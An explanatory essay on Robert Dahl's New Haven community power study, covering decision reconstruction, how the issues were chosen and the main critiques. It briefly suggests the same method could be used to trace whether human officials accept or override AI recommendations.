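# Choosing Issues and Reconstructing Decisions: The New Haven Power Studies and the Audit of Human–AI Disagreements

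## What the New Haven study set out to test

In the New Haven power studies of the late 1950s, a small group of political scientists at Yale University tried to find out who held political power in New Haven, Connecticut. Robert Dahl led the group and reported its main results in *Who Governs?* (1961). The group used decision reconstruction, also known as the decisional method. They took particular decisions, traced who had proposed, opposed and blocked what, and noted who won. Their work became central to the community power debate, a long dispute among social scientists over who runs American cities and how to find out. The method can also be used outside city government. When two parties inside an institution take different positions on the same case, an observer can trace whose position became the outcome, including when one party is an AI system whose recommendation a human official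 may accept or override.

### An unequal city with equal votes

Nearly every adult in an American city may vote, but a few people have a great deal of knowledge, wealth, social standing and access to officials, while most have little. Dahl wanted to know who "actually governs" under those conditions.

New Haven had both political equality and economic inequality. Most adult residents had the right to vote, a fairly high proportion used it, two parties put up rival slates, and officials generally counted the votes honestly, though someone occasionally tampered with the absentee ballots. In 1957, the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's real property. Most of the fifty were companies. The United Illuminating Company, a public utility, had the largest assessment at $22 million, and Olin Mathieson, which had bought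 the old Winchester firearms works, was assessed at $21 million. Yale ranked only tenth, at $3.6 million, because much of its property was exempt from tax.

Incomes varied just as sharply between wards. The median family in 1949 had an income of about $2,700. One family in forty had $10,000 or more, and over one in five had less than $1,000. In the Thirtieth Ward, the richest, a quarter of families had at least $7,000, while in the Fifth more than half had under $2,000. Recorded incomes were even lower in the First Ward, but three-quarters of its residents were Yale students. Schooling followed a similar pattern. Nearly half the adults in the Thirty-first Ward had attended college, compared with one in thirty in the Twenty-seventh.

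Political writers had already offered several accounts of who governs a city like New Haven, and Dahl thought that anyone with a superficial knowledge of the city could argue persuasively for each of them. Competing parties might govern with the voters' consent. Interest groups might govern, with the parties as little more than collections of them. A social and economic elite might run things behind a democratic front, as Robert and Helen Lynd had argued about Muncie, Indiana. Or a gifted politician might use all of these for his own purposes. Dahl's study responded in particular to Floyd Hunter's version of the elite theory. Hunter had concluded in 1953 that business leaders ran Atlanta, based on the reputations of local leaders among knowledgeable informants.

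In *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff (2007) interprets Dahl's two preparatory papers, from 1957 and 1958, as the start of a counterattack on Hunter and on C. Wright Mills, whose book *The Power Elite* (1956) made a similar claim about the whole United States. Domhoff is a partisan in this dispute, since he reanalyzed the New Haven evidence and rejected Dahl's conclusions, but his interpretation is fair about the timing and the targets.

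Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, then graduate students at Yale, were Dahl's principal assistants. Both later defended the approach in print, Wolfinger by attacking the use of reputations as evidence and Polsby in a companion volume, *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963). Domhoff calls New Haven a declining city, notable only as the home of Yale. Dahl granted that studying one community allows a scholar only to explore the question, but argued that New Haven was in many respects typical of American cities. Von der Muhll (1977), in *Robert A. Dahl and the Study of Contemporary Democracy*, objected that Dahl had not explained why he wished to argue this, and asked what evidence supported generalizing from New Haven to American politics at large.

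### Power as a difference between two probabilities

The New Haven study began from an idea in Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), that A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do what B would not otherwise do. In one of Dahl's examples, a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody credits him with power over them, since they would have kept right anyway. In another, a policeman at an intersection where most traffic goes straight ahead orders the drivers to turn, and they do. The policeman has power over them because most would otherwise have gone straight.

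The last clause makes power a comparison between a world in which A acts and a world in which A does not, and Dahl wrote the comparison as a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B does some thing x if A takes an action w, and let p₂ be the probability that B does x if A does not take it. The amount of A's power over B, with respect to x and by means of w, is

M = p₁ − p₂

Dahl's example is a student called Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl asks him to read it, the chance stays the same, so M is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 and the request gives Dahl no power. If Dahl threatens to fail him in the course, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M reaches its maximum of 1 when A always gets B to do something B would otherwise never do. M can also be negative. If a father's request that his son stay home and mow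 the lawn always makes the son go swimming instead, the father has what Dahl called negative power.

Dahl added two further conditions that seem obvious but are hard to apply in fieldwork. A and B must be connected in some way, and A's attempt must come before B's response. The timing condition guards against a common mistake, which he illustrates with a company president who announces policies that the top officials promptly follow. The president seems to run the firm until an investigator finds that the head of the sales department had proposed each policy to him first. Reconstructing a decision therefore requires knowing when each person took a position, as well as whose name was on the final order.

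Measuring M is much harder than defining it, because nobody can observe the same decision both with and without A's intervention. Dahl and two colleagues had tried to estimate a version of M for 34 United States senators who sat from 1946 to 1954. They compared how often the Senate passed measures a given senator favoured with how often it passed measures he opposed. Nobody had systematically recorded what the senators did before each roll call, so the researchers used each senator's vote as evidence of his earlier position. This created what Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who takes no position beforehand, guesses which side will win and votes with it appears highly influential, though he has influenced nobody.

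The Senate ranking also showed that influence can vary by issue. Senator Byrd was in the high-influence group on tax and economic policy but in the low group on foreign policy, and Senator Green's position was the reverse. Dahl saw no valid way to combine such results into one score. He asked whether a professor who can bring ten students to a Friday examination has more power than a police department that can stop about half the illegal parking near his office. He concluded that the question has no answer until someone decides to treat the two cases as comparable. The investigator has to make that decision based on the purpose of the research.

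Dahl then criticized Hunter's study without naming it. Hunter had asked leaders in Atlanta to choose ten people from a list of forty to decide on an unspecified project before the community. If he had asked separately about local taxes, schools and bringing in a new industry, the rankings might have differed from issue to issue, as the senators' did. Domhoff replies that Hunter did ask people to discuss their part in the policy issues they thought important, and he dismisses the probability equations as useless. He has a point about the equations, since the New Haven team counted successful and failed proposals and did not try to estimate p₁ and p₂ for the people they studied.

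### Direct and indirect influence

Such a count can detect what Dahl called direct influence. In chapter 12 of *Who Governs?*, a person has direct influence to the extent that he successfully initiates or vetoes policy proposals. Dahl found that only a small number of people, the leaders, had a great deal of it in the issue-areas he examined. An issue-area is a field of policy, such as public education, that includes several decisions. Subleaders had less direct influence than leaders, though the strongest subleaders were hard to tell from leaders. Most ordinary constituents had very little, and many had none.

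Citizens influence decisions indirectly when elected leaders consider voters' real or imagined preferences in choosing what to adopt or reject. A citizen who has never proposed anything can therefore still affect the result. Dahl thought that most citizens had a moderate amount of this influence. He cited the New Haven elections of 1945 and 1955 as examples, because leaders often interpret such results as a preference for certain policies, or at least as acquiescence in them. Leaders also influence one another indirectly, each adjusting his proposals to what he believes the others will accept.

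A tally of proposals and vetoes misses almost all indirect influence. Dahl conceded that he could not measure this influence, and he drew its distribution only as a schematic diagram. He explained that leaders both respond to their constituents' preferences and shape them, and he doubted that direct evidence could separate the two effects.

Dahl argued that leaders would shape citizens' preferences most strongly if the same people led in every issue-area, or if the leaders came from one social stratum and had the same aims. Citizens would then depend on a single body of leaders for information, and those leaders could pool their resources to persuade them. If leaders differed from one area to the next and competed for support, citizens would hear of alternatives, and one group's persuasion would offset another's. The argument is plausible, but no observation in New Haven directly supports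 it. Because of this argument, the study gave great weight to whether the leaders in different issue-areas were the same people and wanted the same things, which could be observed.

### The test for a ruling elite

Many people believe that "they" run things, whether the old families, the bankers or a party boss. Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, complained that believers could put this view in a form that nobody could disprove. Show that the visible leaders of a town are no ruling elite, and the believer answers that a hidden group stands behind them. Show that the hidden group does not rule either, and there is another group behind that one. To stop the regress Dahl laid down three conditions that a claim about a ruling elite must meet:

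1. The supposed elite is a well-defined group.
2. There is a fair sample of key political decisions in which the preferences of this group run against those of any other group that might plausibly be said to rule.
3. In those cases the preferences of the group regularly prevail.

Each condition keeps a theorist from avoiding a real test. A theorist who says that bankers rule a city must first say who the bankers are, or he can later add every winner to the group and drop every loser. He must then find cases in which the bankers and others wanted different things. When everyone wants the same outcome, it would happen whether or not the bankers had power, so the case can't show whether they do. Last, the bankers must win regularly, since any group wins now and then. Dahl called it astounding that neither Hunter nor Mills had seriously tried to examine an array of specific cases in this way.

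*Power: A Radical View* (Lukes, 2021), first published in 1974, criticizes the New Haven group's insistence on conflict and traces it through their writings. For Dahl, a key issue had to involve actual disagreement between two or more groups, and Polsby held that direct conflict comes closest to an experimental test of people's capacity to affect outcomes. Lukes points out that Dahl's 1957 definition of power has no such requirement, because A can change what B does without open conflict. *Who Governs?* is also looser than the 1958 paper. It offers as a rough test of influence how often a person initiates an important policy over opposition, vetoes policies others propose, or initiates a policy that nobody opposes. The last of these would not qualify as a test case under the 1958 conditions. Lukes sees a contradiction here, and thinks the looser test reflects a better insight than the method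 could use.

The test can rule out a supposed elite, but it cannot show who governs instead. *Who Governs?* therefore considers five possible patterns. The first, which the 1958 conditions are meant to test, is covert rule by the Economic Notables, Dahl's term for the city's leading business and property figures. The others are a grand coalition around an elected chief executive, a looser coalition of chieftains who bargain with one another, a set of separate domains whose leaders leave each other alone, and rival domains whose leaders fight each other.

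### Why so much depends on the issues

The claim that an elite rules is about key decisions in general, but an investigator can reconstruct only a few of them. Suppose the owners of downtown property win all ten disputes over tax assessments in a decade and take no interest in the schools. A researcher who studies the assessments will find a ruling elite, while one who studies ten disputes over schools will find none, and both will have applied the third condition correctly. The second researcher would also be wrong to count the owners' absence as a defeat, because they had no preference for anyone to override. Studying both kinds of dispute does not settle the matter, because the result then depends on the proportion of each, and the condition does not specify how often an elite must win to prevail "regularly."

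The requirement of disagreement further limits which issues can be studied, even before the researcher chooses any. A grievance that never became a public dispute cannot enter the sample, however much it mattered to those who held it. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this their main objection in 1962, arguing that some people have influence precisely because they can keep an issue off the agenda. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Baldwin answers on Dahl's behalf that the objection applies to only one of the six working measures of influence in Dahl's book, the count of initiations and vetoes, and leaves his 1957 concept of power intact. That seems right about the concept, but it does less to support the New Haven findings on who led in each issue-area, because they rest on that count.

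No city keeps a register of its key decisions, so researchers cannot sample them at random. Someone has to judge which matters are important enough to include, and the fairness of the sample depends on that judgement. Dahl chose three issue-areas: urban redevelopment, public education and the political parties' nomination of candidates.

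## Choosing the issues: redevelopment, education and party nominations

Researchers who reconstruct decisions must choose fields of policy and then particular decisions within each field. Choosing the fields well is of little use if the decisions studied are trivial disputes.

### The three areas

One of the opening questions of *Who Governs?* is whether the same people make different kinds of decisions, and Dahl could not have answered it by studying a single issue area. During the fieldwork, the team also realized that leadership might follow one pattern in nominations and elections and another in education and redevelopment.

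The areas also had to be ones where an elite's influence would be visible. Besides the Economic Notables, Dahl had listed the city's social elite, whom he called the Social Notables. He reasoned that if they had much influence over public officials, a study of their part in redevelopment, education and nominations ought to reveal it. A group that stays out of the city's largest affairs is unlikely to be running the smaller ones. The inference assumes that the Notables wanted something in these areas, which critics soon disputed.

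Urban redevelopment, also called urban renewal, was the federally funded programme under which cities bought and cleared land and resold it for new uses. Dahl chose it largely for its size, and described New Haven's programme as the largest in the country by present and potential cost. Later figures support this relative to population. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, reproduces figures by Robert Alford and Michael Aiken for a measure of programme size based on federal grants. In 1966 New Haven scored $790.25 per resident, nearly fifteen times the mean of $53.51 for all cities and more than eight standard deviations above it. For a city of about 160,000 people, that comes to well over $100 million. Federal grants generally covered only two-thirds of a project's net cost, so total spending was higher.

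Redevelopment also affected business directly, because it changed who owned land in the city and what neighbouring land was worth. The Economic Notables had a stake in this because they controlled property in New Haven, which was why Dahl had put them on his list.

Redevelopment was a good issue to study in New Haven because the programme there was so large, but it would have been a poor choice in many other places. At the end of 1963, fourteen years after the federal programme began, 29 per cent of cities with 100,000 to 250,000 people had no project in the execution phase. A researcher who followed Dahl's reasoning in one of those cities would have had to find the largest local issue outside redevelopment.

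Education was the largest item in New Haven's budget, taking between a quarter and a third of it. Large property owners had reason to watch this spending even if their own children went to private schools, because at a uniform tax rate the fifty largest would have paid nearly a third of the property tax money that went to the schools. The school system also employed many people, and parents and teachers both had organizations that could press for what they wanted.

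Dahl included party nominations, which involve no large public spending, because they determine who can hold office. New Haven's voters chose their mayor from the two parties' candidates, and the mayor appointed the Board of Education and the officials who ran redevelopment. A group that controlled nominations could therefore influence the schools without proposing anything about them. Nominations had also mattered earlier in the city's history, when politicians from immigrant families, with little wealth or social standing, used their popularity with voters to win office, which gave them legal authority and city jobs to hand out.

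All three areas belong to government. In *Democracy's Power Structure*, his 1962 review of Dahl's book, the sociologist Dennis Wrong pointed out that private firms also make decisions that broadly affect a city, such as where to locate a plant. Dahl recognized this, but a company's decision to move a factory out of New Haven would not appear in any of his three areas.

### The decisions within each area

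For redevelopment, Dahl took eight decisions from the years 1950 to 1958:

- creating the Redevelopment Agency, the city body responsible for the programme
- building and extending the Oak Street Connector, a highway into downtown
- redeveloping the Oak Street area, a poor neighbourhood beside the highway
- creating the Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent citizens whom Mayor Richard Lee appointed to support the programme
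- redeveloping the Church Street area, in the downtown shopping district
- redeveloping the Wooster Square area
- the Long Wharf project, near the harbour
- negotiating with a jeweller named Savitt over the price of his property

The education list also has eight entries, from 1953 to 1959:

- selling the old high schools to Yale and building two new ones
- a proposal to change the procedures for promoting teachers
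- major appointments in the school system
- an eye-testing programme for pupils
- a proposed ratio plan for salaries
- the school budgets
- a proposal for dealing with delinquency
- proposals to spend more on school libraries

For nominations, the decisions were both parties' choices of mayoral candidate in seven elections. New Haven elected its mayor every two years, so the seven elections ran from 1945 to 1957 and involved fourteen nominations.

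Several of the school entries are proposals, which matters because Dahl's method counts vetoes. If he had listed only the measures the city adopted, the record would have omitted every successful veto, and people who were good at blocking proposals would have looked powerless.

The entries differ greatly in size. The Church Street project covered a large part of downtown, while the Savitt negotiation concerned one shopkeeper's property. A researcher drawing up such a list has to decide whether to count a bargain inside a large project as a separate decision, and the choice can change who seems to win. Suppose the mayor gets his way on a project and a landowner gets his way on the price of one lot. If the researcher lists these as two decisions, each man has one success. If the researcher treats the price as a detail of the project, the mayor has one success and the landowner has none. If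 the researcher counts the price separately but also divides the project into its boundaries, road plan, federal application and choice of developer, and the mayor prevails on each, he has four successes to the landowner's one.

New Haven offers a real case of this. Domhoff's *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* quotes interview notes made by Dahl's team. Harold Grabino, who worked for the Redevelopment Agency, told one of Dahl's assistants that the city would generally lease land in its South Central Project and keep the ownership. The First New Haven National Bank wanted to own its site, and Grabino expected it to get its wish. Dahl's list includes the jeweller's bargain but not the bank's. This is only one employee's account, and one more entry would not overturn Dahl's results, but it would have added a success for the city's largest bank.

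Nominations gave the researchers less room for judgement, because elections come at fixed intervals. Once Dahl had settled on the office of mayor and a span of years, he could take every nomination in that span without deciding whether each was important enough to include. The drawback is that nominations are a different kind of decision from the rest. Each party chose its own candidate, so a party leader prevailed over rivals inside his party, and the contest between Democrats and Republicans came later, at the polls.

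The three lists also cover different years, which matters because Dahl found that leadership changed after Lee first won election in 1953. Before then, separate sets of leaders ran their own areas and mostly left each other alone. Under Lee, an executive-centered coalition formed, an alliance of groups held together by the elected mayor. The education list begins in the year of Lee's election, so it covers little of the older pattern. The redevelopment list goes back to the creation of the agency in 1950, but most of its entries are projects that Lee's administration carried out. Wrong gives the period of the study as 1955 to 1959, which would put all of it under Lee. The nominations go back furthest, to 1945, and include four elections that Lee did not win. They are therefore more useful than the other two lists for judging whether Lee's prominence was a lasting feature of the city.

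### Polsby's criteria for important issues

Dahl's reasons for choosing the three areas mix several standards: cost, interest to business and control of office. Polsby tried to make the standards explicit in *Community Power and Political Theory*, so that a researcher could rank a city's issues and study those at the top. He proposed four criteria:

1. how many people the outcome affects
2. how many different kinds of community resources the outcome distributes
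3. how much of these resources it distributes
4. how drastically it alters the existing distribution of resources

Resources here include money, land, jobs and public office. The table ranks the three areas on each criterion. The ranks are rough, and someone else could reasonably assign some of them differently.

| Criterion | Urban redevelopment | Public education | Party nominations |
|---|---|---|---|
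| People affected | Residents and traders in the cleared districts, and others through taxes and traffic (3) | Pupils, parents, teachers and taxpayers (2) | All residents, through the choice of mayor (1) |
| Kinds of resources | Land, federal grants, building contracts, housing, roads (1) | Teaching, jobs, school buildings (3) | Office, legal authority, city jobs, appointments (2) |
| Amount distributed | Federal grants of about $790 per resident by 1966 (1) | A quarter to a third of the city's budget (2) | No sum of money directly attached (3) |
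| Change to the existing distribution | Whole districts bought, cleared and resold (1) | Usually small from one year to the next, apart from the new high schools (3) | Small when a party renominates a sitting mayor, possibly large when a new one takes office (2) |

All three areas do well on at least one criterion, which supports Dahl's choice, but their order of importance depends on how the criteria are weighted. Adding each area's ranks gives redevelopment 6, nominations 8 and education 10, where a lower total means greater importance. If the number of people affected counts double, redevelopment and nominations tie at 9. If it counts triple, nominations come first with 10 and redevelopment has 12. Polsby's list has no weights, so the researcher has to choose them, and the evidence from New Haven cannot show which weights are right.

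Some of the criteria are also hard to apply even individually. The number of kinds of resources depends on how finely someone sorts them, since building contracts and jobs on building sites could be one kind or two. The amounts in the table are hard to compare because the redevelopment figure totals the grants for all the city's current projects, while the schools spend their share of the budget every year. Over enough years, the schools could spend more. Nobody has a unit for comparing either amount with the value of being mayor.

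Because Polsby defined importance by outcomes, proposals that fail raise a further difficulty. A rejected plan to change how teachers win promotion leaves the existing distribution unchanged, so a literal reading of the fourth criterion would rank it at the bottom. The sensible remedy is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the other side had won, but this requires estimating the effects of a policy that nobody carried out. The same problem affects the choice of areas. By the time Dahl wrote, redevelopment was an obvious choice because its promoters had made it enormous. If opponents had stopped the programme in 1950, it would have cost almost nothing, and a researcher ranking issues by the amount they distributed would probably have overlooked a striking use of power.

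The lack of thresholds causes the most trouble when a researcher chooses decisions within an area. The sale of the old high schools ranks high on all four criteria, as it affected thousands of families, involved land, buildings and money, and changed where children went to school. Eye testing affected many pupils, but it distributed one modest service and changed little else. The Savitt negotiation directly affected one owner and involved one payment. A researcher could follow Polsby's criteria and still keep either the high school sale alone or all three decisions. A rule that a decision must directly affect at least a tenth of the city's residents might keep eye testing but would exclude the Savitt negotiation. A rule that it must redistribute a large sum would exclude both.

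Andrew McFarland added four more criteria in *Power and Leadership in Pluralist Systems* (1969). Wolfinger acknowledged that neither Polsby nor McFarland had provided a threshold for telling important issues from unimportant ones. Adding criteria does not remove the difficulty, because the researcher then has more rankings to reconcile and still no cutoff.

The choice of issues can depend heavily on the kind of resource a researcher has in mind. In Seattle, Delbert Miller, who identified the city's leaders by reputation, reported that the most important issue decided during his research was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have barred employers and unions from requiring union membership for a job. The issue ranks very high by the number of people affected but very low by the amount of public money distributed, since the law would have shifted bargaining power between employers and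 unions. Most of the businessmen Miller had named as the city's most influential people favoured the law but were afraid to support it publicly, and it was defeated. A researcher who chose issues by the amount of city money involved would have missed this defeat, which counts against the idea that those businessmen ruled Seattle.

Polsby's criteria also leave out the disagreement that Dahl's 1958 test requires, so the two standards can favor different issues. A school budget that everyone accepts ranks high on the money spent and the people affected but fails Dahl's test. The quarrel with Savitt ranks near the bottom on all four criteria, but in it a businessman and the city government disagreed over a price.

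## Checking whether the chosen issues are a fair test

Critics of the New Haven study agreed that redevelopment was important. But they argued that the Notables had little opportunity to take part in nominations and little reason to take part in school decisions, so their absence from both proved nothing. They also objected that Dahl had left out companies' own decisions about jobs and investment.

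### Party nominations

Domhoff regards a nomination as a matter of procedure because it settles who will hold an office, not what the government will do. The choice of candidate would bear on the test only if different mayors pursued different policies on matters that concerned business, and he sees no evidence that they did. He adds that business leaders could reach Mayor Lee through campaign money and personal contact, so they had no need to pick the candidate.

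His other objection is that most Notables could not have held party office even if they had wanted to, because both parties required their leaders to live in the city and most Notables lived in the suburbs.

Wolfinger answered critics who had made the same point by noting that about a third of the Notables did live in New Haven. Dahl listed 231 Social Notables and 238 Economic Notables, with 24 people on both lists, so about 150 of the 445 Notables lived in the city. The residence rule explains why some 300 Notables were missing from the party leadership, but not why the other 150 were. The rule also did not stop a suburban banker from telling a party chairman that he would pay for one candidate's campaign and not another's. A banker who blocked a candidate this way would have counted as a leader in Dahl's sense, if someone had told the researchers about it.

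The procedural objection is harder to answer. Dahl included nominations because they determine who ends up in office. The mayor's office may well have mattered, but that doesn't show that the Notables cared who held it. *Who Governs?* gives better evidence that they cared, since it reports that most of them originally opposed Lee. When Lee won in 1953, the Notables lost a real disagreement of the kind the 1958 test requires. But they lost it at the polls, and Dahl's list for this area covers only the parties' choices of candidate. Whether the defeat harmed them also depends on whether Lee went on to do things they disliked, and Dahl and Domhoff disagree about that.

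The nominations are good evidence that the Notables did not choose the city's mayors, but weak evidence about whether the Notables got the policies they wanted from those mayors.

### The schools and the Board of Finance

Dahl wrote that most Social Notables and many Economic Notables in New Haven sent their children to private schools, and that their interest in the public schools was "ordinarily rather slight." Notables who lived in the suburbs had suburban schools. Dahl found that no Economic Notables and only a handful of Social Notables played any role in the eight school decisions. Domhoff replies that this finding has no theoretical relevance, because nothing suggests that the city's business leaders cared about such minor matters.

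Wolfinger's defence is that the Economic Notables had a stake in city politics wherever they lived, because they controlled property in the city. This is a good reply for some of the eight education decisions, but a business elite had much to lose on at most half of them. Four plainly involved public money: the sale of the old high schools and building of new ones, the ratio plan for salaries, the school budgets and the proposals to spend more on libraries. A large taxpayer could reasonably have ignored the other four, which were eye testing, promotion procedures, delinquency and appointments.

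Polsby's general position suggests a different reply, that a group which ignores the schools does not govern them. His *Community Power and Political Theory* attacked the assumption that the wealthy must rule because they are wealthy. Wolfinger cites a very rich family the Lynds found in Muncie that took no part in civic affairs. The reply works against the claim that an elite runs everything in a city, but it is much weaker against the claim that an elite gets its way whenever it cares about the outcome, which is closer to what Domhoff believes.

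Domhoff agrees with Dahl that what business leaders wanted from the school system was control of its spending, and New Haven had a body that controlled it. The mayor appointed a Board of Finance, most of whose members came from business. The Board had two powers that affected the schools:

- It recommended a tax rate, which the elected Board of Aldermen could raise but not lower.
- It prepared spending estimates for each department, which the aldermen could cut but not increase.

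Suppose school officials asked for $5 million and the Board of Finance allowed $4.6 million. The aldermen could cut that figure further but could not restore it to $5 million. They could raise the tax rate but could not spend the extra revenue on the schools. The schools would have lost $400,000 before any elected alderman voted. A researcher who reconstructed only the aldermen's vote might find a budget that passed with little dispute.

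Dahl knew about the Board of Finance. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) quotes his statement that the Economic Notables mainly wanted to prevent tax increases, and that their best weapons were usually the mayor and the Board. Dahl also reported that mayors appointed businessmen to the Board to reassure other businessmen about the city's finances. Yet Bachrach and Baratz point out that he discussed changes in tax rates and assessments only in general terms and did not study the Board's decisions or their effects on the schools. This is the strongest criticism of the education list, because the Board could limit the largest item in the city's budget and its members came mostly from the group whose power Dahl was testing.

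Domhoff goes too far, though, when he concludes that Lee could do nothing for the schools without the approval of business. According to Dahl, the Notables got their way most easily under a strong mayor who agreed with them, or under a weak mayor if the Board supported them. Lee was a strong mayor who appointed the Board's members, and he may have picked businessmen he expected to accept his budgets. Comparing what the schools requested each year with what Lee wanted them to have and what the Board allowed would show whether business had power over the schools. It did if the Board regularly cut requests that Lee supported, but cuts that Lee also wanted are no evidence of that power.

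### What a single usable issue can show

If we set aside nominations and most of the school decisions, redevelopment is the main area in which we could observe a business elite winning or losing. Dahl thought that few local policies could matter more to the Notables than efforts to save downtown. His case therefore does not depend on all three areas being equally relevant, because if the Notables failed to dominate the issue they cared about most, it seems unlikely that they dominated the rest.

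The argument has some force, but a group may also win more easily on quieter matters. A bank could let the mayor run redevelopment while getting what it wanted on tax assessments, which fewer people follow.

The evidence is much weaker when the other two areas drop out. Suppose an elite that prevails "regularly" wins 70 per cent of its contests with other groups. If the three areas were independent contests, such an elite would lose all three with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or about once in 37 cases, so three defeats would be a good reason to reject the claim that it rules. With only one area, an elite that really did rule would lose, and so appear not to rule, 30 per cent of the time.

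Dahl's eight redevelopment decisions probably only partly solve this problem, because they were not independent. The same mayor and agency carried out most of the projects, and a bargain over one project affected the next. If the decisions had been independent, an elite that wins 70 per cent of its contests would win three or fewer out of eight only about 6 per cent of the time. If a single understanding between Lee and downtown business had settled all eight, they would count as one contest, and the probability of the elite losing would again be 30 per cent. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

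Redevelopment is also a contest only if Lee and the Notables wanted different things. In Dahl's account, Lee had to coax, bargain with and threaten people, including the Notables, to get the support he needed. Domhoff believes the downtown business community and Yale backed the programme earlier and more strongly than anyone else. If he is right, the mayor and the business community both got what they wanted, and the case cannot show which of them had power. The school budget would then be almost the only test of a business elite in the three areas, and Dahl did not examine the Board of Finance there.

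Wolfinger complains that the critics make Dahl's evidence on redevelopment look thinner than it was. Bachrach and Baratz wrote as if Dahl had inferred that Lee's Citizens Action Commission was weak simply from its failure to oppose Lee. Wolfinger replies that this was only part of a mass of evidence against business dominance. That is a fair defence of Dahl's conclusion about redevelopment, but more evidence about redevelopment does not make up for the lack of a second area. Even if that conclusion is right, the study shows only that the Economic Notables did not direct the city's largest programme.

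### Visible issues and private decisions

Domhoff calls Dahl's choice of issues arbitrary because Dahl picked those that seemed visible and important, without asking business leaders or well-informed observers for their own lists. Redevelopment was receiving heavy newspaper and magazine coverage when Dahl was planning the study. Petras (1970), in *Aseptic Neutrality*, similarly objects that Dahl relied on the issues' "reputation" for importance among New Haven residents. Residents may know little about what affects them, and powerful interests may have shaped their opinions. The objection is awkward for the New Haven group because Wolfinger had attacked Hunter for relying on reputations.

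Petras overstates his point, because the cost of redevelopment and the schools' share of the budget are on record. Polsby also tried to replace impressions of importance with explicit criteria. Still, Dahl could easily have asked fifty people from different parts of the city to name its most important disputes, and their answers might have revealed gaps in his list.

According to *Power in New Haven* (1972), a reassessment of Dahl's book, Dahl almost entirely ignored Black residents, although most of the important issues that came to a head in the early 1960s were about their treatment. Its examples are school busing and a dispute over integrating housing estates. Dahl could not have reconstructed disputes that took place after his fieldwork, but he did describe an earlier one over housing. A businessman named Lebov tried to put up metal houses for poor Black tenants in a mostly Italian working-class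 neighbourhood. The white residents organized, won the support of politicians and stopped him.

Dahl presented the case as an example of citizens getting involved in politics. Petras objects that Dahl never asked what it meant for the people who would have lived in the houses. The case involved an open disagreement and a successful veto, but it fits none of the three areas, so neither the residents who won nor the people who lost appear in Dahl's lists of decisions. A fourth area, housing, would have included them.

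Petras's main complaint is that Dahl studied only issues that government officials decide. Most people care a great deal about jobs, income and economic growth, and private companies make many of the decisions that affect these. When a company leaves a city or reduces production there, tax revenue and employment fall, and the mayor has to respond. According to Petras, redevelopment itself began when corporations were considering leaving New Haven and politicians designed the programme to keep them. If so, a researcher who credits Lee with initiating redevelopment has overlooked the corporate threat that prompted it. Petras makes this claim only in general terms, and supporting it would require evidence about which companies threatened to leave and when.

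The simplest defence of Dahl is that he was asking who governs, and that private decisions are outside government. In his review, Wrong described the book as mainly about government. Including private decisions would not necessarily help the theory of a local ruling elite. A company that closes its plant despite protests from the workers and the mayor has prevailed, but it controls only its own plant, and some of the companies in New Haven had their headquarters elsewhere. Domhoff would remove eight executives of such companies from Dahl's list of Economic Notables. A study of plant closures might therefore find that outside corporations limited what anyone in New Haven could do, including local bankers. Petras, who stresses the growth of absentee ownership, would probably welcome that result, and he is right that Dahl's evidence cannot rule it out.

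Petras also argues that recent decisions are a poor guide to power when one side has been winning for a long time. He imagines a group that has got its way for a hundred years and then loses one dispute in 1958. In another example, the owners of factories worth $100 million give a union a five-cent raise. A tally of recent decisions would show one win for the union and none for the owners. This is a good reason not to measure who is better off by counting wins. The argument is weaker against a study of who prevails in current disputes, because a group that is gaining power will start to win disputes long before it catches up in wealth.

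A better list of issues would not have settled the whole argument. Kenneth Newton's *A Critique of the Pluralist Model* (1969) rates Dahl's methodology far above Hunter's but finds that Dahl's results were in some ways not very different from those of the elite theorists. Dahl also found direct influence concentrated in a few people, though not the same few in every area. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to how Dahl and Hunter interpreted and appraised their data.

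### Twenty-nine issues in Lawrence

One remedy for the problem of choosing issues is to study many more of them. Schumaker (1991), in *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power*, examined 29 issues that arose and reached a resolution in Lawrence, Kansas, between 1977 and 1987. He based his approach mainly on Dahl's, but he deliberately included routine issues and what he called nonissues as well as the important and controversial ones. The list covers six fields:

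| Field | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| Structure and leadership of the city government | 3 |
| Economic development | 6 |
| Protection of neighbourhoods | 4 |
| Restrictions on individual choices | 4 |
| Public services and welfare | 7 |
| Downtown | 5 |

Schumaker and his assistants also interviewed 239 participants and surveyed more than 2,000 citizens to learn what they wanted on these issues. He identified the city's notables with a ranking by reputation, much as Hunter had done, and then checked whether their preferences matched the outcomes. This method meets Dahl's demand for a well-defined group without assuming that its members have power.

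Three of the issues show why preferences must be measured separately for each issue. In 1979 the city commission decided to replace an old toy factory with a parking lot. City staff and downtown business people supported the plan, and the city built the lot even though 58 per cent of the citizens with informed and clear preferences opposed it. In 1982 a newly elected commissioner asked the city manager, Buford Watson, to resign because critics thought he favoured business and the well-to-do. The Chamber of Commerce and 70 per cent of the citizens who knew about the dispute defended Watson, and he kept his job. Soon afterwards, residents of East Lawrence asked the commission for stricter zoning on 700 lots to keep out apartment buildings and businesses. Most notables opposed the change, but the commission approved much of it by three votes to two.

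Under Dahl's 1958 conditions, Watson's case cannot show whether business leaders had more power than the public, because both wanted him to stay. The parking lot and the zoning change are more useful, but a researcher who studied only one of them would have missed that their outcomes differed. Business interests defeated public opinion on the parking lot, while the notables lost on the zoning change.

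A longer list lets a researcher discard the issues on which everyone agreed and still have some left. It also reduces the damage if one area turns out to be irrelevant, as happened with the New Haven schools. It makes the results more precise too, although less than one might expect. If a group wins 20 of 29 contests, or 69 per cent, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 86 per cent, even if the 29 were independent and chosen at random. If the group had a stake in only ten of them, the range would be much wider.

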